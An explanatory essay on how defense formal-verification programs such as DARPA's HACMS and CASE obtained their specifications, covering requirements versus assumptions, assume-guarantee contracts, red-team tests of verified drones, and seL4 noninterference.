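# Where defense verification programs obtained their formal specifications

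## What a formal specification is and where one can come from

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its formal specification, which is a description, written in a mathematical language, of what the system must or must not do. Engineers usually write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and a small checker inside the assistant accepts or rejects every step. A proof covers every case that falls under the specification, including those nobody thought to test.

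For decades, formal verification was rare because proofs took so much labor. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an 8,700-line operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years to prove correct. The labor required is now falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs, produced with the company's model Claude, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that these proofs rule out crashes at 239 entry points, under stated assumptions about execution and bounds on the inputs.

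Making proofs easier to produce does not correct a bad specification. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof, but it cannot detect a mistake in the theorem it is given, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) stresses. Kleppmann expects the hard part to become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" to mean the same thing, but *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes them. A requirement states what people want to be true in the world. A specification describes how the machine must behave where it meets the world, in terms of things the machine can detect or control. Environmental assumptions, which are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, connect the two. Borrowing terms from grammar,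 Jackson and Zave call requirements "optative", because they express wishes, and assumptions "indicative", because they state what is true regardless of anyone's wishes.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments, but the controlling software receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked, so a rule about when to lock and unlock is enough to meet the customer's requirement.

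Jackson and Zave fix the vocabulary before writing any formula. They list each term beside an informal description by which a person could recognize the thing in the world, so that "Coin" stands for an event in which someone inserts a valid coin. The choice of terms decides what the requirement is about. A customer might want control of a turnstile, the right people inside, or a profitable zoo, but a list with only coins, pushes, entries and locks limits the requirement to controlling the turnstile.

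They also give conditions that a requirement must meet before programmers can implement it directly. The machine must share every event the requirement mentions and control every event it constrains, and the requirement's own conditions must refer only to the past or present.

### A drone and a fence

Suppose a customer wants a small drone to stay inside a field. The requirement in ordinary language is "the drone must not leave the field". Take only the eastern side, where the fence stands 500 meters from the launch point, and let x(t) be the drone's true distance east of that point at time t. The formal property is then:

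*for every time t, x(t) ≤ 500*

No program can obey this directly, because x(t) is a fact about the world and the software has only a number from a satellite receiver. Call the successive readings s(1), s(2) and so on. The software can also send one relevant command, "turn back". A specification that it can follow is:

*for every reading k, if s(k) ≥ 473, send "turn back"*

The 473 comes out of the assumptions, which here carry invented but plausible numbers:

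- **Position sensing.** Each reading is within 3 meters of the true position, and a new one arrives every 0.1 second.
- **Wind.** It never blows harder than 10 meters per second. In such wind the drone never moves outward faster than 15 meters per second, and once told to turn back it stops moving outward within 22.5 meters. (That is the stopping distance from 15 meters per second at a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared.)
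- **Start.** The first reading is below 473.

Whenever a reading triggers a new "turn back" command, the previous reading was below 473, so the drone was then less than 476 meters out. It flew at most 1.5 meters in the tenth of a second between the two readings, so it is less than 477.5 meters out when the command is sent. It needs at most 22.5 more meters to stop, so it stays short of 500 meters. The same reasoning applies to each later approach to the fence, so the property holds for the whole flight.

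If the receiver reads 30 meters short, because of a fault or an attacker's false signal, the reading is 470 when the drone crosses the fence, and the rule does not yet call for a turn. A gust of 20 meters per second from behind could also carry the drone over the line even though the command went out in time. The proof is still correct in both cases, even if the drone ends up outside the fence.

HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, put a fence monitor of this general kind on a quadcopter and a helicopter (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017).

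### Four claims, and the two that a proof can settle

In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) breaks the question "will this system do what the customer wants?" into four claims that must all be true.

| Rushby's claim | In the fence example | What can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requirements satisfy the customer's intent | Staying west of the 500-meter line is what the customer needs | Interviews, reviews, trials |
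| The assumptions correctly describe the world | Sensor error and wind stay within the stated limits | Measurement, flight tests |
| The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions | Turning back at 473 keeps the drone inside 500 | Proof |
| The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions | The code sends the command at every reading of 473 or more | Proof |

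The rows split according to what each claim compares. Requirements, assumptions, specifications and code are all documents that people can write in mathematics, so a proof can connect one to another. The customer's intent is a state of mind or an institution's position, and the wind is a physical phenomenon, so neither can be a term in a proof. Engineers use "validation" to mean checking requirements against intent and assumptions against the world ("are we building the right system?"). Verification means checking the specification against the requirements and the code against the specification ("are we building the system right?").

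A proof can easily be sound even though the requirement is poor. For example, a drone that never takes off satisfies the fence property, and so does one that turns back from the fence and lands on people.

Even for claims that a proof can settle, Rushby wants a further argument that the tools can be trusted and that the formal documents mean what their readers take them to mean. Fisher and colleagues give an example. Xavier Leroy proved that CompCert, a C compiler, produces machine code that behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011 John Regehr, who had built a tool that feeds random programs to compilers, reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware, both of which Leroy's proof assumed to be correct. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the part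 that the proof covered. I read this, if anything, as good news for proof, but it also shows that a proof's assumptions are the place to look when a verified system fails.

 The result speaks well for proof, and it also indicates where to look first when a verified system fails.

Rushby also puts the matter in numbers. Call a system faulty if any of the four claims is false. A system with no fault cannot fail, so the chance of failure on a given use is:

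*P(failure) = P(failure, if faulty) × (1 − P(no fault))*

If an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system has no fault, and a faulty system of this type would fail once in 100 uses, the chance of failure on any given use is one in 1,000. A proof can raise the assessor's confidence only by removing doubt about the specification's logic and the code. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure that the requirements and assumptions are all correct, even a perfect proof cannot raise confidence in the whole system above 90 percent.

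Aviation certification has a similar boundary. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) reads DO-178C, the guidelines for software on civil aircraft, as dealing entirely with the claims in the table's two "proof" rows. The guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby writes that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out.

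### Contracts between components

A vehicle runs many programs, and each depends on others. A component's assumptions therefore include properties of the rest of the vehicle. An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds.

Split the fence software in two. A navigator computes the position, and a fence monitor decides when to turn back.

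- **Navigator.** Assumes a clear signal from at least four satellites. Guarantees a position within 3 meters of the truth every 0.1 second.
- **Fence monitor.** Assumes a position within 3 meters of the truth every 0.1 second, and an outward speed of at most 15 meters per second. Guarantees that "turn back" goes out before the drone is 477.5 meters from the launch point.

These two contracts fit because the navigator's guarantee covers what the monitor assumes about position, and an engineer can check this without reading either program's code. If a supplier then swaps in a cheaper receiver and the new navigator guarantees position only to within 5 meters, each program still meets its own contract, but the contracts no longer fit. The check fails before anyone flies, and changing the threshold from 473 to 471 makes the contracts fit again.

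Neither component guarantees the satellite signal or the speed limit, so both become assumptions of the whole drone, and somebody has to validate them at that level. A different hazard arises when two contracts each assume what the other guarantees, because the argument can then be circular. Rushby discusses the same problem in written safety arguments, where the remedy is to let each claim rely only on earlier claims.

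Fisher and colleagues report that engineers in HACMS attached contracts to a model of the vehicle's architecture and used those contracts to check properties of the whole system with a tool named AGREE.

### Where the statements come from

*Specification* (Rozier, 2016) reviews ways to obtain specifications for aerospace systems. People can write them by hand, which can be accurate but takes long training. Tools can extract them from English documents, but unstated assumptions cause problems for the tools, and it is hard to measure how closely the result matches what the designers meant. Other tools infer specifications from existing code or from recordings of a running program. These tools don't help at the design stage, when there is no code, and they turn whatever the old program did into the standard for the new one.

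Preparing formal specifications and system models takes a lot of work. For one study of an automated air traffic control design, Rozier's team spent over 100 person-hours preparing the specifications and the model, which a computer then checked in less than 10 hours. A larger follow-up took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computing.

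A few properties take almost no work to specify. "The program does not crash" means much the same thing for any library, which probably helps explain how Claude could prove it across 123 of them. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that worked on HACMS, says that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels are also fairly easy to specify. It argues that outside that group, a precise and coherent specification often does not exist. Clients who say they have one produce two slides, or 7,000 pages of prose that the system stopped matching months ago. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF format for another DARPA project, but the resulting specification neither described what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do.

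Safety and security add another difficulty. Systems engineers like requirements to be positive and testable, stating what the system shall do. DARPA's *CASE*, which sets out a program on this problem, explains that security requirements tend to be "shall not" statements, which DARPA treats as untestable. The drone's fence is also a "shall not" requirement, and a thousand flights inside it do not show that the drone will never leave. Proof suits such requirements well, but somebody has to think of the bad event first.

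Software can catch some defects in a specification before anyone uses it. Rozier describes a vacuity check, which detects clauses that make no difference. If the receiver's output stopped at 400 meters, the rule about readings of 473 would never apply, and the check would flag it. A realizability check tests whether any system could satisfy the specification whatever its surroundings do, and "stay inside the fence in any wind" would fail this check. Neither check can detect a mistaken requirement, such as a fence the customer drew in the wrong place.

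AI can draft specifications as well as proofs, with mixed results so far. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, documents a September 2025 seminar at which Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented an experiment. People and AI agents worked on the same design task, a search-and-rescue drone. The agents wrote well-formed documents but lost context and committed to details too early, and the talk called their output "specifictions". Agents have improved a great deal since. But current research such as *AuXSpec* (2026) still starts from programming problems that are already written out, while a defense program often has to begin by finding out what the problem is.

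### The programs, and what to ask of them

Several of the best-documented attempts come from three DARPA programs. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) began in August 2012 with a plan for three 18-month phases, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Its air team's final report came out in October 2017, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) was new when its manager presented it in 2017 (Richards, 2017). *DARPA program is applying systematic functional grammars to increase cyber resiliency* (Iriarte, 2018) reported one of its contracts in July 2018, and DARPA now lists the program as complete. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* deals with vehicles that contain learning-enabled components, such as neural networks, whose behavior comes from training.

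Four questions apply to each of these projects, and to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove that AI systems will not harm people. Did the specification come from a customer, a regulation, an older system, or the engineers' own judgment? What vocabulary was it written in, and could that vocabulary express what people cared about? What did the proof assume about the world? Who validated the specification, and how? Validation is the easiest of these to skip, since a project can finish its proof without it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recommends assigning the review of specifications to named people with allotted time, because it is otherwise the layer that "will silently fail to happen".

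## Security requirements for a military helicopter and a quadcopter

DARPA gave the HACMS air team a broad aim, vehicle software that remote attackers cannot exploit, and the team turned it into statements precise enough to prove. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the team, which also included Boeing, Galois, the University of Minnesota and Data61, the Australian laboratory that developed the seL4 kernel.

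The Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models (SMACCM) team worked on two aircraft. One was a hobby quadcopter, open to every HACMS researcher, which the team rebuilt and named the SMACCMcopter. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Only researchers with organizational ties to the helicopter could work on its software.

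### What the team took for granted

The team first had to decide who counts as an attacker. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assume that an authorized user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. They argue that engineers should not decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone.

This assumption spared the team the hard problem of defining a bad order, which would have meant writing down which flights are dangerous or when a mission is worth an aircraft. They only had to ask whether an order came from someone entitled to give it. But an attacker who takes over an operator's identity gets all the operator's powers, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward defense against that.

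They also assume that an attacker can always block the radio, either by jamming the signal or by flooding the receiver with messages. Flooding works even if every message fails the authorization check. The team therefore could not require that the aircraft always carry out its operator's orders, because no software on board can make a message arrive. They could require something weaker:

- The aircraft rejects every command that lacks authorization.
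- It carries out authorized commands in good time, provided nobody is blocking the radio.
- When it detects such an attack, it takes some action chosen beforehand to keep itself safe or save the mission.

Fisher and colleagues describe the threat model for HACMS as a whole. It assumed that attackers know everything about the system, including its source code, but have no physical access to it. The program concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once over a wide area. It also assumed that the hardware was correct, to limit the work.

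### From lists of attacks to requirements

The team drew the content of the requirements from two public catalogs maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) describes attackers' methods. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes the flaws in systems that let attacks succeed.

The team used CAPEC to work from the top down. It looked at known attacks and made sure that its design covered the general principles of security: identifying and authorizing users, protecting communication and stored data, checking content, and keeping the system available. From those principles it wrote requirements for the whole aircraft. Cofer and colleagues give two examples. One is "The UAV executes only well-formed commands from the ground station" (a UAV is an unmanned air vehicle). The other requires the aircraft to switch to a predefined behavior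 whenever it loses its link to the ground.

An order is "well-formed" if it has the right structure and comes from the right sender, so even an order to fly into a hillside can be well-formed. The requirement refers only to messages, keys, senders and links, not to people on the ground. This suits the decision to trust the operator completely. It also makes the requirement provable, since the software can inspect a message's format and check its encryption.

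The team used CWE to work from the bottom up. It went through weaknesses that many attacks exploit, such as arithmetic overflow, poor separation between parts of a system, and memory errors, and tried to eliminate each kind everywhere. It addressed memory errors largely through Ivory, a programming language designed by Galois. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the features of C that cause most of the trouble, such as pointer arithmetic, null pointers and variable-length arrays. Engineers who write in Ivory get memory safety without having to specify it for each program.

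Both catalogs record what people have already found, so an entirely new kind of attack would be in neither. The bottom-up route is less exposed to this problem, because even a new way to exploit memory errors will fail if the software has none.

### Proving where a command came from

To turn requirements about the whole aircraft into statements about its parts, the team described both aircraft in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which is used to list a system's hardware and software components and the connections between them. They then built Resolute, a tool for constructing arguments about AADL descriptions.

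Take the requirement that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. Cofer and colleagues split it into two claims. One is that the encryption works, so that only the ground station can produce a message that the Decrypt component accepts. The other is that every command reaching the motors has passed through Decrypt. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, give the rules for this part. In slightly simplified form, they are:

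*A component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries either sensor data or only decrypted messages.*

*A connection carries only decrypted messages if nothing can alter its contents and its source is either Decrypt or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.*

Resolute starts at the motor controller and applies the rules backward. The motor controller gets its commands from the stability and navigation component. That component gets them from the command and telemetry component, which gets them from Decrypt, so the argument succeeds. Gacek and colleagues also show a variant in which a radio-control component, included for safety, can send commands without going through Decrypt. Under the same rules, Resolute reports a failure and marks the connection responsible.

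The team had to change the rules for the real quadcopter, which had seven times as many software components as the simplified model. Its data flowed in loops, and a rule that checks each component by checking the one before it never finishes on a loop. Instead, they computed the set of all components that a message can reach before it passes through Decrypt, and argued that the set was complete and that no component in it had access to the motor controller.

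As worded, these rules let sensor data through, so they do not protect against a false satellite signal. They also treat a component that receives only decrypted messages as a trustworthy source, which is correct only if the component's code does not generate commands of its own.

Resolute checks that an argument follows from its rules, but users can write any rules they like. Gacek and colleagues state that experts must judge whether the rules are good.

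### Which ground station may command what

Part of the helicopter's specification already existed. NATO's standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, defines messages that let any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* reports that NATO ratified the standard in 2002 so that member nations could support joint operations with their own drones and ground stations. The standard has five levels of interoperability. At levels 1 and 2, a station only exchanges or receives data, and control begins at level 3. According to the standard's draft text, NATO members agree to implement it "in whole or in part" to reach the level they want.

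NATO's aim was compatibility, but the levels also work as permissions. A message that sets a new waypoint needs different authority from one that moves the camera. Cofer and colleagues drew two properties from this:

- The aircraft never acts on a message from a station whose level is too low for it.
- The aircraft grants a station a level only if this fits the aircraft's current state and the permissions that people set at the start of the mission.

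They proved both with AGREE, the contract-checking tool. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with an arithmetical example. A system receives a whole number below 10 and must produce a number below 50. Inside it, component A feeds component B, and component C adds the outputs of A and B.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
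| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Input below 20 | Output below twice the input |
| B | Input below 20 | Output below the input plus 15 |
| C | Nothing | Output equals the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

AGREE checks the assumptions in order and then the final guarantee. The system's input is at most 9, which meets A's assumption. A's output is then at most 17, which meets B's assumption. B's output is then at most 31. C has no assumption to check, and the sum is at most 48.

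The same contracts fail if the values can be fractional. An input of 9.9 allows A to produce 19.7 and B to produce 34.6, which add up to 54.3. AGREE would return such a counterexample, showing the engineer that a contract is too weak or an assumption is missing.

Working from contracts alone greatly reduces computing time, as Cofer and colleagues found with the controller of a medical infusion pump. Their analysis of a single model of the whole controller ran for more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. When they split the model into components with contracts, the analysis took four and a half minutes.

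The team added an authentication component and a level of interoperability (LOI) manager to the helicopter. The contracts below are invented and simplified, but they show how the proof can be divided.

- **Authentication.** Assumes that only genuine stations hold valid keys. Guarantees that every message it passes on carries its sender's true identity.
- **LOI manager.** Assumes that the identity on each message is true. Guarantees that it grants a level only when the mission's permissions and the aircraft's state allow it, and that it forwards a message only if the sender currently holds a sufficient level.
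- **Flight and camera interfaces.** Guarantee that they act only on messages that the LOI manager has forwarded.

The authentication component guarantees what the LOI manager assumes. If the camera moves in response to a message, the interface must have acted on that message, which means the LOI manager forwarded it. The sender therefore held a sufficient level, which the LOI manager had granted properly. This establishes both properties for the whole aircraft. One assumption remains, that only genuine stations hold valid keys.

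The real proof must also account for time, because whether a station holds a level depends on earlier messages. AGREE contracts can therefore refer to the past. AGREE's model checker uses a form of induction. It shows that the property holds for the first few steps, and that whenever the property has held for that many steps in a row, it also holds at the next.

AGREE assumes that the contracts of the lowest-level components hold, so engineers have to establish them separately by checking or testing the code. The proof also takes the permissions as given. If an officer enters the wrong station before takeoff, the aircraft will accept that station's commands and every contract will still hold.

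Across several projects, Cofer and colleagues found errors while translating English requirements into AGREE contracts, before any proof began. They found others through model checking. Some components could not have been built because their requirements contradicted one another.

### What the team proved

By the end of Phase 1, the SMACCMcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved for the whole system:

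1. The software is memory safe.
2. It drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
3. Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually leads the motor controller to act.

The third property is needed because a quadcopter that ignores all messages would satisfy the second. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the third property is weaker than the team's own requirement that commands take effect in good time.

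In Phase 2 the team gave the quadcopter two computers, as on the helicopter. A flight computer kept the vehicle in the air, while a mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. Klein and colleagues list four properties for the mission computer: only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer, no other messages reach it, the cryptographic keys never leak, and untrusted software such as the camera's cannot influence the flight. The design achieves this mostly through its layout, in which seL4 isolates the camera software in a separate compartment whose only route to the flight computer is through a small, trusted cryptographic component.

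Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that they have proofs about the kernel and how it sets up the compartments. The step from those proofs to the four properties is still an informal argument, and it assumes that the cryptography is strong and correctly implemented.

The property about untrusted software does not apply directly to the helicopter. Its camera can lock on to a point on the ground, calculate the coordinates and put the aircraft into an orbit around it. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Cofer: "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself." Users want the camera to influence the flight, so a rule forbidding this would be wrong. Klein and colleagues instead say that the mission software must check the data it gets from the camera.

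In Phase 3 the team added a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary bug. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's version functionally correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. With the geofence, nobody has to specify which camera data is trustworthy, only where the aircraft may go. The geofence conflicts with the assumption that an authorized user may order anything, unless an authorized user also sets the boundary or can remove it.

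### What the red team tried

DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a red team to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. The red team had the source code, design documents, models and analysis results. It told the researchers what problems it found so that they could fix them in the next version.

| Stage | What the red team could use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
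| Baseline | Six weeks with the original vehicles | Took over the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks, wireless attacks only | No way into the SMACCMcopter |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks, plus full control of the camera's compartment | Destroyed the camera software; could not leave the compartment or disturb the flight |
| Phase 3 | An infected USB device and malicious camera software on the helicopter | Neither could take the helicopter out of its permitted area |

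In the baseline attacks, the red team instructed the quadcopter to stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the vehicle themselves. They got into the helicopter through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. Klein and colleagues write that in 2013 the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, Boeing had designed the helicopter's software for safety rather than security, and its engineers believed it immune to attack.

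In Phase 2, the researchers gave the red team control of part of the vehicle, because real aircraft will always carry some unverified software and the test assumed that an attacker had already compromised it. The red team launched its attack from inside the SMACCMcopter while it was flying.

The final helicopter flight took place in February 2017 near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. An infected device was plugged into the USB port normally used for the flight-data drive. On the unprotected software, its virus spread from the data logger and disabled the camera. In a separate attack, the camera's software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The upgraded software stopped both attacks.

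The red team's final report states that the verified components showed "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" and describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack." DARPA adds that a later public attack at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, also failed.

This is strong evidence, partly because the same kind of attackers with the same access had easily broken into the original vehicles. Proof cannot supply this kind of evidence. Klein and colleagues say the in-flight attack served to uncover assumptions or interfaces that the researchers had missed, so it was validation as well as a test of the code.

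But the red team worked mostly within limits that the researchers had set. Phase 1 excluded hardware attacks and anything that required physical access. Jamming was out of scope because the requirements already conceded that it could happen. Misuse by an authorized user could not count as a failure, since the requirements define any command from such a user as legitimate. Phase 3 relaxed one of these limits by simulating a disloyal maintenance worker with a USB device. The tests provide little evidence about the others, and six weeks without a break-in cannot show that a patient state attacker would fail.

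*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a design for existing drones that combines seL4's isolation with monitors that run during flight. The design addresses software bugs and stealthy attacks that need no break-in, and it secures MAVLink, a message protocol that many drones use.

### Tools that suggest requirements

The HACMS team had drawn its requirements from catalogs and its own reasoning. In CASE, a later DARPA program, researchers investigated whether tools could do part of this work for engineers who are not security specialists. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting toolset, BriefCASE. Two of its tools, GearCASE and DCRYPPS, generate security requirements from an AADL model of a planned system.

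Laddaga, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems*, explain how DCRYPPS works. The designer supplies a model of the system, a list of conditions that must always hold, and a level of acceptable risk. The tool then reasons like a mechanic with a broken machine:

1. It takes one condition and supposes that the system has violated it.
2. It lists the components that could have caused the violation, the most likely first.
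3. For each component, it searches a database for attacks that could have this effect.
4. When it finds one, it adds a requirement that the component withstand that attack, treats the component as safe, and looks for another cause.
5. It stops when only ordinary breakdowns remain, or when the remaining risk is below the designer's limit.

The example is a quadcopter that flies from Nantucket to Martha's Vineyard, navigating with a satellite receiver and a second sensor that picks up ground-based radio beacons. The designer sets two conditions: the sensors must not disagree by more than a set amount, and the aircraft must not stray too far from its planned path. From these conditions, DCRYPPS finds that an attacker could fake either sensor's signal or tamper with messages to the flight controls. It then generates requirements for the autopilot program and the networks.

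The tool can propose some conditions from the list of parts, but the designer has to add the rest by hand. If the designer doesn't write that the aircraft must stay away from an airport, the tool won't produce a requirement about airports. The attack database limits the results in the same way. The condition about the planned path also has a weakness, because the autopilot uses its own sensor readings to calculate its distance from the path. An attacker who fed both sensors the same false position could send the aircraft off course without violating either condition as written.

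Cofer (2019), *Cyber-Resilient Architecture Patterns*, includes an early sample of tool output that pairs an attack called "command injection" with the requirement that a certain connection carry only well-formed data. The wording is almost the same as that of a requirement the HACMS team had written by hand. Cofer notes that engineers must still decide whether each such requirement applies and fill in the details. For this one, the details include what "well-formed" means for that connection.

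BriefCASE records those decisions. An engineer either imports a suggested requirement into the model or rejects it and writes down why. A document lists the rejected requirements and the reasons, so a later reviewer can see them. HACMS's published papers do not include such a list. An imported requirement becomes a goal in the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is secure, and stays open until there is evidence for it. Some requirements come with a contract that AGREE can check.

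In a test on a surveillance drone, the tools identified the ground station and the mission-planning software as the main sources of danger, and the engineers introduced seven new requirements. To meet them, they added filters that block malformed messages, a monitor for forbidden zones, another that detects when the planning software stops responding, and a check on the ground station. The station must send evidence that nobody has altered its software before the drone accepts its commands. HACMS had trusted any station with the right keys, so this check closes part of the gap left by trusting authorized users. The drone now rejects commands from a loyal operator's infected computer, but it still accepts them from a disloyal operator whose computer is clean.

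Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, then gave the tools to its own engineers, who had no experience with formal methods. The engineers used the tools to connect wireless tablets for pilots and soldiers to the avionics of the CH-47F transport helicopter. The attacks in the final demonstration, held in a company facility in December 2021, included malicious code on a tablet, harmful data and reports of aircraft that did not exist (Cofer, 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*).

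The engineers wrote the specifications for the filters and monitors themselves and finished on time and within budget, but they had help from the researchers, so it is hard to tell how well such a team would do alone. They also ran into limits on what the specification language could express, and seL4's proofs did not yet cover the helicopter's processor.

### Who writes the specification in DARPA's newer programs

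DARPA's recent efforts mostly aim to enable more people to do this work. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) develops tools that guide non-experts toward software designs that are easy to verify, and reduce the work of repairing proofs after the software changes. Hatcliff (2025) reports that Collins is using HAMR, a CASE tool, in PROVERS for an experimental version of the software infrastructure of its "Air Launched Effects" drones. HAMR generates code from an architecture model and can produce Rust, a memory-safe language, with contracts attached. Product engineers would then state the contracts, as they did on the CH-47F, and tools would do more of the proving.

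DARPA lists the expertise required, the cost of training, developers' habits and rough tools as drawbacks of formal methods, but not the difficulty of deciding what the software should do. This omission may be reasonable for the flaws DARPA cares most about here, since memory errors and badly checked input are wrong in almost any program.

For data formats, DARPA's SafeDocs program developed ways to capture the rules that files follow in practice, rather than those in the official documents, and to write them in a form that computers can check. DARPA reports that this removed ambiguity from the formats, while Galois was less positive about its own work on PDF. Both accounts can be true, because a rule drawn from existing files can be precise and still preserve a mistake that many of those files share.

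## Isolation in the seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel kept the HACMS red team inside the camera's compartment, and researchers have proved a theorem about its ability to do so. The idea behind the theorem is much older than seL4 and grew out of attempts to make computers follow the military's rules for classified documents.

### From classified documents to separate boxes

Every paper document has a classification, and every reader has a clearance. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard La Padula turned this system into two rules for programs. A program may read only data at or below its own level and write only data at or above it. The second rule stops a highly cleared program from copying a secret into a file that anyone can open, so information can move up through the levels but never down.

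*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes how badly these rules fitted working systems. A print spooler, the program that queues files for a shared printer, has to read files at every level, so it runs at the highest. It should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but deleting is a kind of writing, and the rules forbid writing to a lower level. Designers exempted such programs from the rules and called them "trusted processes", although nobody had formally specified what a trusted process had to do.

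The ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, had the same problem. An officer reviewed every message going down to the less classified system. The designers built the Guard on a kernel that allowed information to flow only upward, so the programs that sent messages down had to be exempt from the kernel's rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than the project had planned.

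Rushby proposed starting from hardware instead. If each function has its own box and only the necessary cables connect the boxes, many of the security problems disappear. His example is a unit that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" box handles the readable messages, and a "black" box faces the network. Data can get from Red to Black through the encryption device or through a bypass for packet headers, where a small program checks that the data looks like a header. Red's software is too large to verify, but this matters little as long as no other cable connects the two boxes.

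Because separate boxes are expensive, Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which lets the boxes share one processor while each behaves as if it had its own machine. The kernel only has to maintain the separation and the permitted channels. The system's designers handle clearances, secrets and the purpose of each box.

### What noninterference requires

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) expressed such policies mathematically. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing it does changes what the other group can see. A policy is a list of such statements. The military rules become "no one at a higher level interferes with anyone at a lower level", and complete isolation becomes "no one interferes with anyone else".

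The definition that follows is the one in Rushby (1992), *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. A machine starts in a fixed state and performs actions one at a time, and each action belongs to a domain, such as a user or a partition. The policy lists which domains may interfere with which. For a sequence of actions α and a domain D, purge(α, D) is what remains after deleting every action by a domain that may not interfere with D. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a that belongs to D:

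*the output of a after α = the output of a after purge(α, D)*

Take two partitions, Flight and Camera. Flight writes the aircraft's position to a page of memory, and Camera reads the page to label its pictures. Information may flow from Flight to Camera, but not back. Suppose the sequence is:

1. Flight writes position 40.
2. Camera reads the page.
3. Camera saves a picture.
4. Flight writes position 41.

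If Flight now reads the page, it gets 41. Purging for Flight deletes Camera's two actions, and Flight still gets 41, so the condition holds here. Flight may interfere with Camera, so purging for Camera deletes nothing, and the condition does not limit the information Camera can get from Flight.

Suppose the kernel sets a "seen" mark on the page whenever Camera reads it, and Flight can look at the mark. Flight finds the mark set after steps 1 and 2, but not after step 1 alone, which is what the purge leaves. The outputs differ, so the machine is insecure. Hostile camera software could send Flight any message, one bit at a time, by reading or not reading the page.

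Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one. Rushby proves that three conditions on single steps are enough:

- A domain's output depends only on the part of the state that the domain can see.
- An action by a domain that may not interfere with D leaves D's view unchanged.
- If two states look the same to D, they still look the same to D after the same action in both.

The rest is an induction on the length of the sequence.

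The encryption unit needs a different definition. Red may reach Crypto and Crypto may reach Black, but Red may not reach Black directly. Purging for Black would delete everything Red does, leaving Black with no messages to send, so a correctly working unit would fail the test. Such policies are called intransitive because permission does not carry over from one link to the next.

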